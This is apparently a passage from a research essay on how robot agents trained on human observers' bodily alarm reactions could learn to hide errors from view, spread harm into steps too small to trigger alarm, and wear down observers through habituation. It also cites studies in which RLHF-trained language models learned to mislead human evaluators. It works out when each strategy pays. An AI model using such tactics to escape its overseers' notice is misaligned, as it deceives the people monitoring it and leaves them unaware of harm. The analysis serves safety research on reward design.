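*Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that people who trust an automated system more spend less time monitoring it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

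Laboratory studies of the ErrP may therefore overstate how alert observers will be. Achanccaray and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed had programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. People have good reason to watch a robot that fails this often. As a learning robot improves, they have less reason to watch it, and its remaining errors become less likely to alarm them. Even if the robot does nothing to hide these errors, the penalty for each one shrinks, which weakens the incentive to eliminate them.

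### Whether hiding is cheaper than taking care

With an alarm reward, hiding beats taking care when

cost of hiding + w × alarm left after hiding < cost of care + w × alarm left after taking care

where the costs are losses of task reward and w is the weight on alarm. Hiding costs nothing if the quickest route already runs behind the cereal box, and a great deal if it requires a long detour. Care is cheap if the arm only has to stay a little farther from a glass, but the agent can't buy it at any price if it lacks the skill to avoid the error. The incentive to hide should thus be strongest on tasks that the agent can't yet do well.

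An agent that works out of sight also avoids alarming the observer with harmless surprises. If alarm is weighted heavily enough, training can therefore favor hidden work even over flawless work in full view.

No one has measured whether hiding errors is easier than avoiding them for an agent trained on bodily reactions. The best evidence that hiding can be easier comes from language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

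The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a reward based on different human judgments. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, based on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
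| Questions, based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't checking less thoroughly.

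These errors were visible, but people didn't recognize them. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem. The program it wrote before training was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and its error was easy to locate.

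Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the misleading answers, and that, for these models, making wrong answers convincing was easier than making more answers right. They were small models working on hard problems. A more capable model that could solve the problems would gain less reward by hiding mistakes.

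The researchers did not intend to produce misleading models, and what happened inside these models did not resemble deliberate sabotage. A method that detected flawed programs almost perfectly when a model had been trained to write them on purpose did little better than guessing on the programs these models wrote.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which examined how RLHF changed AI assistants' language, supports the general pattern less directly. After RLHF, the share of responses with the top rating increased by 48%, to more than 80%, and four kinds of misleading language became more common. On a set of political questions, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8% and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 4.1%. These results show that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but they don't show how many errors people overlooked.

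Training could also affect how carefully people review an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tired overseers approve plans quickly, and that developers may treat these approvals as signs of success. Training would then favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage people to check less. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

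### Whether exploration leads to hiding

An agent can learn to hide its errors through ordinary trial and error, without understanding what an observer is. It only needs to make errors in different circumstances and receive different rewards for them. For example, errors on the open table might lower the reward while errors behind the box don't.

The pattern of missed errors therefore matters more than their number. Suppose one decoder misses 30% of errors at random, while another misses every error made behind the box and no others. If 30% of errors happen behind the box, the two are equally accurate at first. The first decoder's misses make the agent's penalties too light, but the agent can't make those misses more likely. With the second decoder, the agent can move its errors behind the box, and the decoder's accuracy will then fall as the agent learns.

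*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports similar evidence from automatic checkers for language models, where wrongly approving an answer is generally more damaging than wrongly rejecting one. Systematic rejections of good answers mostly slow learning, but wrong approvals that follow an exploitable pattern can stall it or make performance collapse. When training treats the lack of a reaction as approval, it wrongly approves any error the observer doesn't perceive.

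An agent can't time its errors to moments of inattention if it has no information about where the observer is looking. But if the observer is often inattentive, the average penalty will still be lower, and the agent will have less incentive to take care.

Training with live observers, as in the Bremen and taxi experiments, is short, but it may be long enough for an agent to learn to hide its errors. The camouflage experiment is evidence that a person's responses can select for being hard to notice within a single session. It used only 360 searches, 24 in each of 15 generations, and volunteers had an hour to complete them. The problem was easier than the one a robot would face, because each search produced a precise time instead of an uncertain yes or no, and the program had nothing else to optimize.

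Training can also continue long after the person has left. In OpenAI's work, another simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 70 hours of experience and less than an hour of an evaluator's time. A reward function fitted to the evaluator's choices provided the reward in the person's place. A model of an observer's reactions could be used in the same way. If the observer never reacted to errors behind the box, an accurate model would predict no alarm there, and the agent could keep training until it found this blind spot.

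### From judgments to bodily reactions

The evidence from the robot hand and the language models applies only partly to bodily reactions, because both systems learned from deliberate judgments. It applies insofar as judgments and bodily reactions both depend on what a person perceives rather than on what happened. Training on either can therefore favor hiding errors, even if nobody intends it.

Persuasion is less likely to work on an ErrP, which begins before the observer can consider an argument. A good excuse afterwards can't cancel the reaction, but an explanation given beforehand could still weaken it by changing what the observer expects.

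Involuntary reactions also don't involve careful checking, which makes them worse at catching some errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had several minutes, and those judging programs could run tests, yet they still approved many wrong answers. If an error takes several minutes of checking to find, the observer will probably show no immediate alarm, whether or not the agent tries to hide it. The reward then doesn't penalize the error, so the agent has no reason to hide it.

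An accurate task reward can limit hiding. The robot hand was rewarded for appearing to grasp the object because its whole reward came from people's choices. If a sensor had measured whether the hand was holding the object, a fake grasp would have earned no reward. An agent trained on both an alarm reward and an accurate task reward gains from hiding harm only if the task reward doesn't measure that harm. For example, a robot arm couldn't earn the task reward by pretending to clear a table, but it could still avoid alarming the observer by hiding a cup it cracked.

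### Late discovery and other observers

The observer may later find an error the agent hid, such as the cracked cup, and be upset. This might seem to teach the agent not to hide errors.

It can do so only if the sensors are still recording and the algorithm connects the reaction to the right action. By then the arm may be wiping the table, and a simple algorithm would lower the score for wiping. A contextual bandit like the one in Bremen can't make the connection, but an agent that plans ahead can if it has information about the cracked cup and gives later penalties enough weight. If it makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, a penalty one minute later is worth about 0.2% (0.99^600) of an immediate one.

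People are also more likely to eventually find some errors than others. They will soon find a crack in a cup they use every day, but may never find a scratch on the underside of a shelf. Even if the agent learns from late reactions, it may shift from errors that people find later to errors they never find.

Additional observers should help more, provided they wear sensors so that their reactions affect the reward. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of missing an error, the chance that all three miss it is only 12.5%. But these chances are rarely independent. The same box can block the view of everyone standing together, and a robot with a good record gives all of them a reason to stop watching.

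## Acting too gradually to cause alarm

Even an attentive observer with a clear view may not react to an error that builds up slowly. Suppose a robot arm wiping a table pushes a glass one centimeter closer to the edge with every pass. A single ten-centimeter shove would probably alarm anyone watching, but each one-centimeter push may seem harmless.

An agent acts gradually, in the sense used here, when it spreads the same total deviation over more time or over smaller steps. The deviation can be a distance, a wrong angle or extra noise. Let f(d) be the alarm that one step of size d causes. If the alarm from separate steps adds up, dividing a deviation D into n equal steps lowers the total when

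n × f(D/n) < f(D)

Whether an agent can reduce its penalty by acting gradually depends on how alarm grows with the size of a step. If alarm grows in proportion, ten small pushes cause as much alarm as one large one, and the agent gains nothing. If small pushes cause no reaction, the agent avoids the whole penalty. But if alarm rises steeply at first and then levels off, ten small pushes cause more alarm than one large one.

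The harm must also build up without a sudden ending. However slowly the glass reaches the edge, it causes alarm when it falls and smashes. An arm that presses too hard on a plate can wear away the plate's pattern over hundreds of wipes without any sudden event that would cause alarm.

### When slowness reduces harm

Slow movement often does make a robot safer. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, explain a common safety rule for robots that work beside people. The robot must always be able to stop before the two collide, even if the person moves straight toward it. With the values they used, the distance between them in meters has to be at least

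2 × (0.1 + v/5) + 0.1v + v²/10 + 0.004

where v is the robot's speed in meters per second. The first term is how far a person moving at 2 meters per second gets before the robot stops. The next two are how far the robot itself travels, and the last allows for measurement error. At 1 meter per second the robot needs about 80 centimeters of space, and at a quarter of that speed it needs about 34. Slowing down near a person therefore prevents real collisions.

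Slowness also gives people time to step in, but that only helps if they notice something is wrong. The arm that inches the glass along leaves the observer plenty of time to rescue it, but no single push may attract attention. An alarm reward can rise as much when an arm starts the same harmful movement more gently as when it slows down enough to prevent the harm.

### How large an error has to be

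The best measurements of how brain responses grow with the size of an error come from *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2023). Sixteen people used a joystick to steer a cursor to a target. In 30% of the trials, the program suddenly rotated the cursor's direction partway there and kept it rotated until the trial ended. In the last of three sessions, the rotations ranged from 3 to 60 degrees in steps of 3, and participants said after each trial whether they had noticed one. On average, they began to answer "maybe" at about 8 degrees and "yes" at about 12.

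The decoder's output followed a similar course. Its average estimate of the probability of an error rose from 0.21 without a rotation to 0.86 at 60 degrees, increasing roughly linearly up to about 30 degrees and then leveling off. People who needed larger rotations to notice an error also tended to need larger ones to produce a clear brain response (a correlation of 0.60).

For these estimates the decoder received the exact moment when the rotation began. It did much worse when it had to monitor the signal continuously, as it would with a working robot. In the second session, which used only three angles, it detected these shares of the rotations:

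| Rotation | Decoder knows when the rotation began | Decoder monitors continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 62% | 35% |
| 40 degrees | 88% | 60% |
| 60 degrees | 94% | 72% |

The continuous decoder missed about two thirds of 20-degree rotations, though these were well above the size at which people usually began to notice. In the last session it also missed about a third of the rotations that participants said they had definitely seen. For a learning agent, the decoder's threshold matters more than the observer's, because the agent is often not penalized for errors that fall between the two, even though a person sees them and may well object.

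The participants were steering the cursor, so they knew which way it should go. That could make them more sensitive than someone watching a robot. However, Iwane and colleagues found a similar relationship between rotation size and brain response when they played movements back to people in a control experiment.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict them. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, had ten people steer a cursor around falling blocks while the program occasionally turned it 45, 90 or 180 degrees off course for two seconds. The severity of the error had no significant effect on the EEG. A classifier used to tell the angles apart was right between 47.1% and 50.5% of the time, which is about chance.

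The two results are consistent if brain responses stop growing at around 30 degrees, because all three of Spüler and Niethammer's angles are larger than that. An ErrP would then help distinguish slight errors from moderate ones, but not moderate errors from severe ones. Above 30 degrees, an agent would have no reason to divide an error into smaller ones, because four turns of 45 degrees would bring four full penalties, while one turn of 180 degrees would bring only one.

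### One turn of 30 degrees or ten of 3

Below 30 degrees, the answer depends on how the designer turns the decoder's output into a reward. Suppose a robot arm ends up heading 30 degrees off course, after either one turn or ten 3-degree turns. If the output rises linearly from 0.21 to 0.86 over those 30 degrees, which simplifies the measured curve, each 3-degree turn raises it by 0.065.

| Penalty | One turn of 30 degrees | Ten turns of 3 degrees |
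|---|---|---|
| The rise in output above 0.21 | 0.65 | 10 × 0.065 = 0.65 |
| 1 whenever the output exceeds 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the graded penalty, the agent gains nothing by turning gradually, and might even be penalized more, since the curve Iwane and colleagues fitted climbs fastest for small rotations. With the yes-or-no penalty, turning gradually lets the agent avoid the penalty entirely. On the straight line, the output reaches 0.5 at about 13 degrees, so a single turn of 3 degrees stays well below it. Most of the older ErrP systems in Fidêncio and colleagues' table used yes-or-no rewards, so they are more vulnerable to gradual turning. Real readings are noisy, and a few small turns would exceed 0.5 by chance, but so would a few correct movements.

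No known experiment has tested the ten small turns. Iwane and colleagues made each rotation in a single switch, and the arithmetic assumes that an observer judges every turn separately. An observer who remembers where the arm should be going might react to the total drift, which reaches 12 degrees at the fourth turn. If that person reacted then and at every later turn, the gradual course would draw by far the larger penalty. An observer whose expectations shift with the arm would never see a discrepancy of more than 3 degrees.

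Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on the scene. The drift is obvious long before the end if the arm is supposed to reach a plate that the observer can see. But if the arm is carrying something across an empty table to a place the observer doesn't know, the observer can't tell that it is off course.

The two routes also end in different places. An arm that turns 30 degrees at the start of a ten-centimeter movement finishes 5 centimeters to the side of its intended line. If it instead turns 3 degrees before each centimeter, it finishes about 2.8 centimeters to the side. Where harm depends on position and not on direction, the gradual error is partly just a smaller error and deserves a smaller penalty.

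### Brain responses without a clear starting point

Omedes, Iturrate and colleagues (2015) directly tested a different form of drift, in which errors unfold continuously instead of in separate steps. In *Analysis and asynchronous detection of gradually unfolding errors during monitoring tasks*, they recorded the EEG of eight people monitoring a moving trajectory that sometimes went wrong suddenly and sometimes departed gradually from the correct course.

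Omedes and colleagues lined up the recordings by the start of each sudden error, averaged them, and saw the usual brain response. When they did the same for gradual errors, they saw no discernible pattern on the scalp, and they could not train a detector on those recordings. But a detector trained on sudden errors did find gradual ones when it searched the signal continuously, and it also estimated when the response had begun.

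The likely explanation is that people responded to gradual errors later and at varying times, once they had seen enough to be sure, so averaging from the start of the error blurred the responses until none was visible. The researchers supported this by tracing the activity in the detected cases to brain areas that process errors. This part of the evidence is a little circular, because the detector selects stretches of EEG that resemble an ErrP, and their average will tend to resemble one too.

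So gradual errors seem to delay the brain's response more than they prevent it. An alarm reward could still miss them, because decoders learn from short windows cut around the moment of an error, and a gradual error has no clear moment. Even if the decoder detects the late response, the reward penalizes whatever the arm was doing when the observer became sure. The agent could learn that only the last part of a drift is penalized, and stop just short of the point where people react.

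Pulferer, Kostoglou and Müller-Putz (2023), in *Getting off track*, show that continuous errors can be detected in brain activity if the recordings are aligned to the right moments. They analyzed recordings from 20 able-bodied people and one with a spinal cord injury who tried to follow a moving target. A program set the position of a dot or a robot arm partly or wholly from the person's EEG, and because its estimates were often wrong, the error kept growing and shrinking. When the researchers aligned the recordings to the moments when the error was largest, brain activity in the larger of their two datasets differed significantly between correct and incorrect feedback.

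This is good evidence that the brain keeps processing errors that have no clear beginning, but it is less useful to a designer. To find the moments of greatest error, Pulferer and colleagues needed to know where the target was. A designer who knows where the arm should be at every moment can directly penalize its distance from that position, without using anyone's brain response.

Abrupt failures are easier for a decoder to detect. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 people guided a robot arm that sometimes stopped responding and jerked upward by 5 centimeters. The decoder had no information about when these failures would happen, but it detected 70% of them as they occurred. Iwane and colleagues' continuous decoder detected about the same share of 60-degree rotations, but only half that share of 20-degree rotations.

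### Sudden and slow sounds

The startle reflex, a rapid tensing of muscles that in people includes a blink, is the clearest evidence that suddenness matters in its own right. Researchers usually trigger it with a sound that reaches full volume in less than 10 milliseconds. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, suddenness and intensity can partly substitute for each other, so a more intense sound can rise more slowly and still startle, while a sound of only 60 decibels is enough if it begins almost instantly.

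Götz, Pacini and colleagues (2020), in *The startle reflex in echolocating odontocetes*, came close to testing gradual action as defined here. They played bursts of noise to two bottlenose dolphins and a false killer whale. The bursts had about the same total energy and differed only in whether they took 2, 20 or 100 milliseconds to reach full volume. The animals flinched less as this time increased, and the researchers estimated from their models that the flinch would disappear at 141 to 220 milliseconds.

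In this case the same amount of sound, spread over a slightly longer time, caused a much smaller reaction. Similarly, people's skin conductance rises more after a loud noise that starts almost instantly than after one that takes a fifth of a second to build up. But a noise that is loud enough and lasts long enough can damage the ears even if it starts gradually.

Being startled can have lasting effects. In *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation*, Götz and Janik (2011) repeatedly played loud sounds to wild-caught grey seals that were free to swim away. The seals that heard sudden sounds fled, and once they had become more sensitive, they avoided even a familiar source of food near the loudspeaker. When the sounds were just as loud but rose slowly, the seals' attempts to flee either faded or never began. If people respond as the seals did, an agent that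 startles its observer would be penalized again later through the observer's stronger reactions, which gives it a further reason to avoid sudden starts.

Other signals may still register a slow but intense event. Loud sounds that rise slowly do not trigger a startle reflex, but they do cause a defensive change in heart rate. An alarm reward based on heart rate could therefore penalize an event that a reward based on flinching would miss.

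These results may not carry over to robots. They concern sounds, come mostly from non-human animals, and involve fractions of a second, whereas a robot arm's movements often last several seconds. But if a fifth of a second of smoothing is enough to remove a flinch, an agent could smooth its movements that much with almost no effect on its task.

### Robot speed and bodily arousal

Studies of people working near robot arms have mostly varied the arm's speed, not how abruptly it starts. Kulić and Croft (2007), in *Physiological and subjective responses to articulated robot motion*, tested 36 people and showed that software could detect their arousal from bodily signals while a robot arm moved. People also reported less anxiety and surprise when the arm followed a motion plan designed for safety. Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues (2022) report in *User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot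 Collaboration* that fast movements passing close to the person caused the most stress. These movements are also more dangerous, so a reaction to them is an appropriate signal.

Gervasi and colleagues ran their own experiment with 42 people, who assembled a mechanical part with a robot arm whose joints turned at 30, 90 or 270 degrees per second. Participants felt more aroused with every increase in speed, and less safe at the highest speed than at the lowest. Yet they found the arm least pleasant to work with at the lowest speed, and also less helpful, natural and efficient. An agent penalized for the arousal they reported would have learned to move at the lowest speed, the one they liked least.

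Arousal also rose, and people felt less safe, when the arm continued after a fixed 25-second wait instead of waiting for them to press a button. An agent could therefore reduce arousal by letting people set the pace, which is better than reducing it by moving slowly.

Tusseyeva and colleagues tried reducing a robot's speed in direct response to the body. Forty-eight people sorted small parts beside a robot arm while a wristband measured their heart rate. In two of the four conditions the arm slowed as the heart sped up, according to

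new speed limit = old speed limit × (1 − 0.5 × rise in heart rate / 20)

where the rise is in beats per minute above the person's average when the arm was still. A rise of 10 beats therefore lowered the limit by a quarter. The arm followed this rule from the start and did not learn anything.

| Type of path | Time per task, normal speed | Time per task, slowed by heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20.0 seconds | 22.6 seconds |
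| Replanned around the person | 11.8 seconds | 13.5 seconds |

The slower arm took 13% to 15% longer for each task, and people's average heart rate was no lower. On the fixed path they felt slightly less safe, with an average rating of 4.08 out of 5 compared with 4.31 at normal speed. Tusseyeva and colleagues suspect that the slower arm stopped more often and that the stops made people nervous. The difference in ratings is small and only just statistically significant. Participants felt quite safe in every condition, which left little room for improvement.

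The result is evidence against the simple worry that an agent can always keep observers calm by moving slowly. In this setting, an agent rewarded for a low heart rate would have lost time by slowing down and gained no reward. The result is weaker evidence about signals that respond to sudden events, such as ErrPs and startle, because averaging heart rate over four minutes can hide a brief reaction.

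Touch is a harder case. In *Pleasant Stroke Touch on Human Back by a Human and a Robot*, Ishikura, Kitamura and colleagues (2023) used a soft, heated robot hand to stroke the backs of 28 men at an average of either 2.6 or 8.5 centimeters per second. The men could not see the hand and did not know that a person did the stroking in some trials. They found the faster strokes more pleasant and more arousing, whether the robot or a person delivered them. The muscle that produces a frown was also less active during the faster strokes, but skin conductance did not clearly differ.

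An agent trained on these men would learn the faster stroke, which they preferred, if it were penalized for their frowns, but the slower one if it were penalized for the arousal they reported. In the second case, the designer might take the robot hand's slow, careful movement for consideration. The men's preference shows that slower, less arousing behavior can be worse for the person, though this isn't an example of gradual harm, because neither speed harmed anyone.

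### How an agent could learn to act gradually

An agent can discover gradual action without knowing anything about the observer. It needs only fine control over its own movements, not a box or a way to track the observer's gaze, as hiding does. It can also learn in small stages, because a slightly gentler movement may already bring a slightly smaller penalty, and ordinary trial and error is good at building on small improvements. This makes gradual action easier to discover than hiding, at least for an arm that can set its own speed.

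The main cost is time. Acting gradually pays when

w × alarm avoided > task reward lost through delay

Smoothing the start of a movement adds almost no time, but dividing one large error into many unnoticeable ones may take far longer than doing the task properly. The incentive to divide an error this way is greatest when the harm fits into work the agent repeats anyway, such as the extra pressure on the plate.

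Discounting adds a smaller incentive. At the rate used earlier for late discovery, the penalty for a reaction is about 40% smaller if the reaction comes five seconds later (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). An agent that can't avoid alarming the observer therefore still gains by delaying the moment when the observer becomes sure something is wrong.

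## Wearing down the observer's reaction

An agent that can't hide an error or spread it over small steps may still lose less reward as it repeats the error, because people tend to react less to repeated events. Someone who jumps the first time a robot arm sweeps past a full glass may barely react the twentieth time, even if the arm moves just as fast and comes just as close.

Repeating an error in front of the observer gradually weakens their reaction to it. Because the reward depends on that reaction, it then understates every similar error, including accidental ones, and a rising score no longer shows that the agent has improved. Hiding an error does not have this effect, since the observer still reacts fully to the next error they see.

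### What counts as habituation

*Habituation to pain* notes that the usual definition of habituation comes from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues. The definition excludes declines in response caused by tired senses or muscles. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) summarize the paper's list of ten features in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*. The examples on the right are invented.

| Feature of habituation | Example: an arm that keeps sweeping past a full glass |
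|---|---|
| The response falls with repetition and then levels off | The observer's reactions shrink, then stay about the same |
| It recovers at least partly after a pause | The observer jumps again the next morning |
| After several rounds of repetition and recovery, it falls faster or further | The observer gets used to the arm more quickly each day |
| More frequent repetition speeds up both the decline and the recovery | Ten sweeps in a minute have more effect than ten in a day |
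| Weaker stimuli lose their effect faster, and very intense ones may not lose it | Reactions to mild near misses fade, but reactions to a crash may not |
| Repetition after the response has leveled off can delay recovery | Extra sweeps seem to change nothing, but the observer jumps less the next day |
| The decline is partly specific to the stimulus | The observer still reacts if the arm lurches toward them |
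| A different stimulus revives the response to the old one | After a loud bang, the observer jumps at the sweep again |
| The revival weakens if the different stimulus is repeated | Regular bangs stop having this effect |
| Some effects last for hours, days or weeks | The observer is still partly used to the arm after a weekend |

The revival helps rule out other explanations. If the observer's muscles were too tired to flinch, or their ears had adapted to the motor's noise, an unrelated bang would be unlikely to restore the reaction to the sweep. General tiredness also weakens reactions to new events, not just familiar ones.

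Boredom is harder to separate from habituation, since repetition causes both and a new event can end both. But a bored observer's attention has drifted from the robot, so they may miss even a new kind of error, while someone who has only become used to one kind of near miss should still react to another.

### A worker who no longer flinches

A factory worker might flinch at a robot arm on the first day but not a month later. If the arm is safe, the early flinches were false alarms, and without them the worker's alarm is a better indicator of harm. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes habituation as a way of learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up most of what reaches the senses.

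The worker's reactions could fade in the same way beside an arm that they are wrong to trust. The fading is a problem only if a fully informed worker would object to what the arm is doing, and measuring the fading can't show whether they would.

Experience can also mislead the observer. Suppose each sweep past the glass has a 1 in 200 chance of knocking it over. The chance of 100 sweeps without an accident is then 61% (0.995^100). An observer who watches such a run will probably react less and less, much as they would beside a harmless arm, even though the risk on the next sweep is still 1 in 200.

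### How quickly bodily reactions fade

Skin conductance responses often shrink within a few repetitions. *Novelty detection and orienting* reports an almost exponential decline over six repetitions, and a further decline from one block of trials to the next. In *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures*, the response fell over ten repetitions and recovered when the stimulus changed on the eleventh trial. When the original stimulus returned on the twelfth, the response was larger than it had been just before the change, a pattern that tiredness can't easily explain.

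Reactions to threats fade too. *Fluidity of gender identity induced by illusory body-sex change* describes two experiments that gave people the illusion of having a body of the opposite sex. Both included repeated knife threats. Skin conductance responses fell steeply at first and then more slowly, over as many as 12 threats. The researchers' statistical model fitted better when they replaced the number of threats so far, n, with 1/n. On a 1/n curve, half of the total decline happens between the first threat and the second.

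The startle reflex often weakens as well. In *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence*, a neck muscle responded to 56.4% of startling stimuli in the first of four blocks, then to 40.0%, 26.0% and 13.0%. *Prepulse Inhibition of the Acoustic Startle Reflex in High Functioning Autism* reports that the reflex shrank over four blocks, mostly early on, and by similar amounts in people with and without autism.

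Different signals from the same person can fade at different rates. *Habituation of parasympathetic-mediated heart rate responses to recurring acoustic startle* describes children who heard eight startling sounds. By the eighth, none of them moved in response. Their skin conductance responses were smaller from the second sound onward, but every sound still produced a clear one. An agent penalized for causing flinches would have received no penalty for the eighth sound, while an agent penalized for causing skin conductance responses would still have received one.

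Repetition usually weakens these reactions, but it can also leave them unchanged or strengthen them. In *Neurobehavioral Assessment of Sensorimotor Function in Autism Using Smartphone Technology*, children's eyelid reflexes did not weaken over six bursts of noise within five seconds, although such rapid repetition should speed up habituation. *Anxiety and initial value dependence in startle habituation* notes that some people's startle weakened from one trial to the next, some people's grew stronger and some people's stayed the same. Repetition also strengthened the reactions of Götz and Janik's seals. Most of the evidence comes from sounds and other brief laboratory stimuli, not from robots.

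### Security warnings that people stop heeding

Computer security warnings provide better evidence about longer periods. Like near misses, they signal possible harm that usually doesn't happen. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

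In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed the decline over a five-day working week, scanning the brains of 15 people each day while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 in four different forms, such as with a red background or a jiggling motion. They rated how severe each warning was. To separate habituation from general tiredness, the researchers also showed 20 new images of ordinary software each day.

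When people viewed a warning, their eyes came to rest an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed their appearance.

A second experiment tested whether people also stopped obeying warnings. For three weeks, 102 students installed and reviewed apps on their own phones, seeing about five warnings each weekday. Roughly a third of the warnings listed a permission that the researchers had told students to refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. At first, students refused 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and students whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%.

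In a survey after the three weeks, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and about the safe ones at 2.0. Many had therefore accepted permissions they would still have objected to if asked. This resembles the gap between alarm and harm, but the researchers measured concern only once, and saying that something is worrying takes less effort than refusing it.

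The drop in refusals may have had causes other than habituation. Students who refused an app had to find another one, and those who ignored the warnings may have noticed that nothing bad happened. They may also have grown careless after weeks of the same chore. But these explanations apply equally to both groups, and the researchers had assigned students to the groups at random. The slower decline among students whose warnings changed appearance is therefore good evidence that seeing the same design repeatedly played a part.

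Vance and colleagues point out that people can habituate without being aware of it. Asking observers whether they have stopped reacting may therefore not reveal the problem. They also describe two possible explanations for the weaker brain response. The neurons that respond to an image may need time to recover, or the brain may respond less to images it expects. Recent research suggests that both contribute. If expectation matters with robots too, an arm that makes the same error at regular intervals should wear down the reaction faster than one that errs unpredictably.

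### Brain responses to repeated errors

There is less evidence about error-related potentials (ErrPs). In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots* (Fuji and Natsume, 2024), people chose a robot's direction at intersections in a large maze, but the robot went a different way 30% of the time. In the second half of the task, the ErrPs were smaller, theta activity was weaker and a decoder was less accurate.

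Some participants felt bored in this experiment, which is the boredom experiment in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues. But comparing the two halves can't show whether boredom, habituation or tiredness caused the change. A new kind of robot error near the end would have helped to distinguish them, because habituation to the familiar error should have left most of the reaction to the new one intact.

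In the aircraft experiment by Somon and colleagues, only part of the brain's response declined. Participants supervised the simulator in two sessions of about 75 minutes, and the researchers compared the first two blocks of each session with the last two. Theta activity after errors was weaker in the late blocks. In the early blocks, it was significantly stronger after errors than after correct choices, but the researchers found no significant difference in the late blocks. The voltage response did not change detectably. Participants were 97.6% accurate in judging whether the aircraft had chosen correctly, and their accuracy did not decline.

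So one brain signal of an error can weaken while people still recognize the error. A decoder based on theta activity might have missed more of the late errors, though one based on voltage might not have. Participants had to judge every choice, and the simulation waited for their answer. An observer who didn't have to judge each choice would probably become less attentive.

Somon and colleagues could not identify the cause. They mention habituation, but also monotony, fatigue and growing complacency. During a session, average boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a scale of 0 to 10, and average sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 9.

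Other findings suggest that ErrPs are fairly durable. Some decoders have kept their accuracy months after calibration, and the missed grasps in the virtual-reality experiment by Pezzetta and colleagues still produced the usual response on average, even though each participant saw 70 of them. Neither finding rules out habituation, because a reaction could recover between sessions weeks apart, and an average over 70 errors can hide a decline. But the findings make it unlikely that ErrPs vanish after a few errors, as the children's flinches did.

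### When repetition pays

A simple model separates the original reaction from its decline:

alarm at the nth near miss = kₙ × A

A is the size of the first reaction, and kₙ is a factor that starts at 1 and falls with exposure. If we use the chance of a startle as a proxy for its size, k is about 0.23 by the fourth block in the neck-muscle data. The factor rises again after a pause, and it can exceed 1 in someone who becomes more sensitive. Dissegna and colleagues explain that habituation is sometimes specific to the place where it developed, so k may also rise when the surroundings change. The harm from a near miss is not scaled by k, because the glass is as likely to fall on the hundredth sweep as on the first.

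Suppose that sweeping past the glass saves time worth b in task reward, compared with a careful detour. The nth sweep then earns

b − w × kₙ × A

more than the detour would, where w is the weight on alarm. With invented values of b = 0.5 and w × A = 1, and a k that falls by 20% with each sweep, the results are:

| Sweep | k | Gain over the detour | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
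| 2 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.64 | −0.14 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 0.51 | −0.01 | −0.95 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | −0.86 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

An agent that considers only the next reward will choose the detour, because the first sweep loses 0.5, so the observer stays as sensitive as before. An agent that gives enough weight to later rewards will accept four losses to get the gains that follow.

As before, γ stands for that weight. If the sweeps continue indefinitely and γ applies from one sweep to the next, repetition pays when

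0.5 / (1 − γ) > 1 / (1 − 0.8γ)

which is true when γ is above about 0.83. This is a demanding condition for an agent that makes ten decisions a second with a γ of 0.99 per decision. The sweeps would have to come no more than 1.8 seconds apart (0.99^18 ≈ 0.83). With a γ of 0.9999 per decision, one sweep a minute would be frequent enough.

Many training methods also divide training into separate attempts, called episodes, and add up rewards only within each one. Researchers can put the glass back between episodes, but they can't reset the observer's reaction. If the arm passes the glass once per episode, the fading reaction reduces penalties only in later episodes, which don't count toward the current episode's total. The agent then has no incentive to wear down the reaction, whatever its γ.

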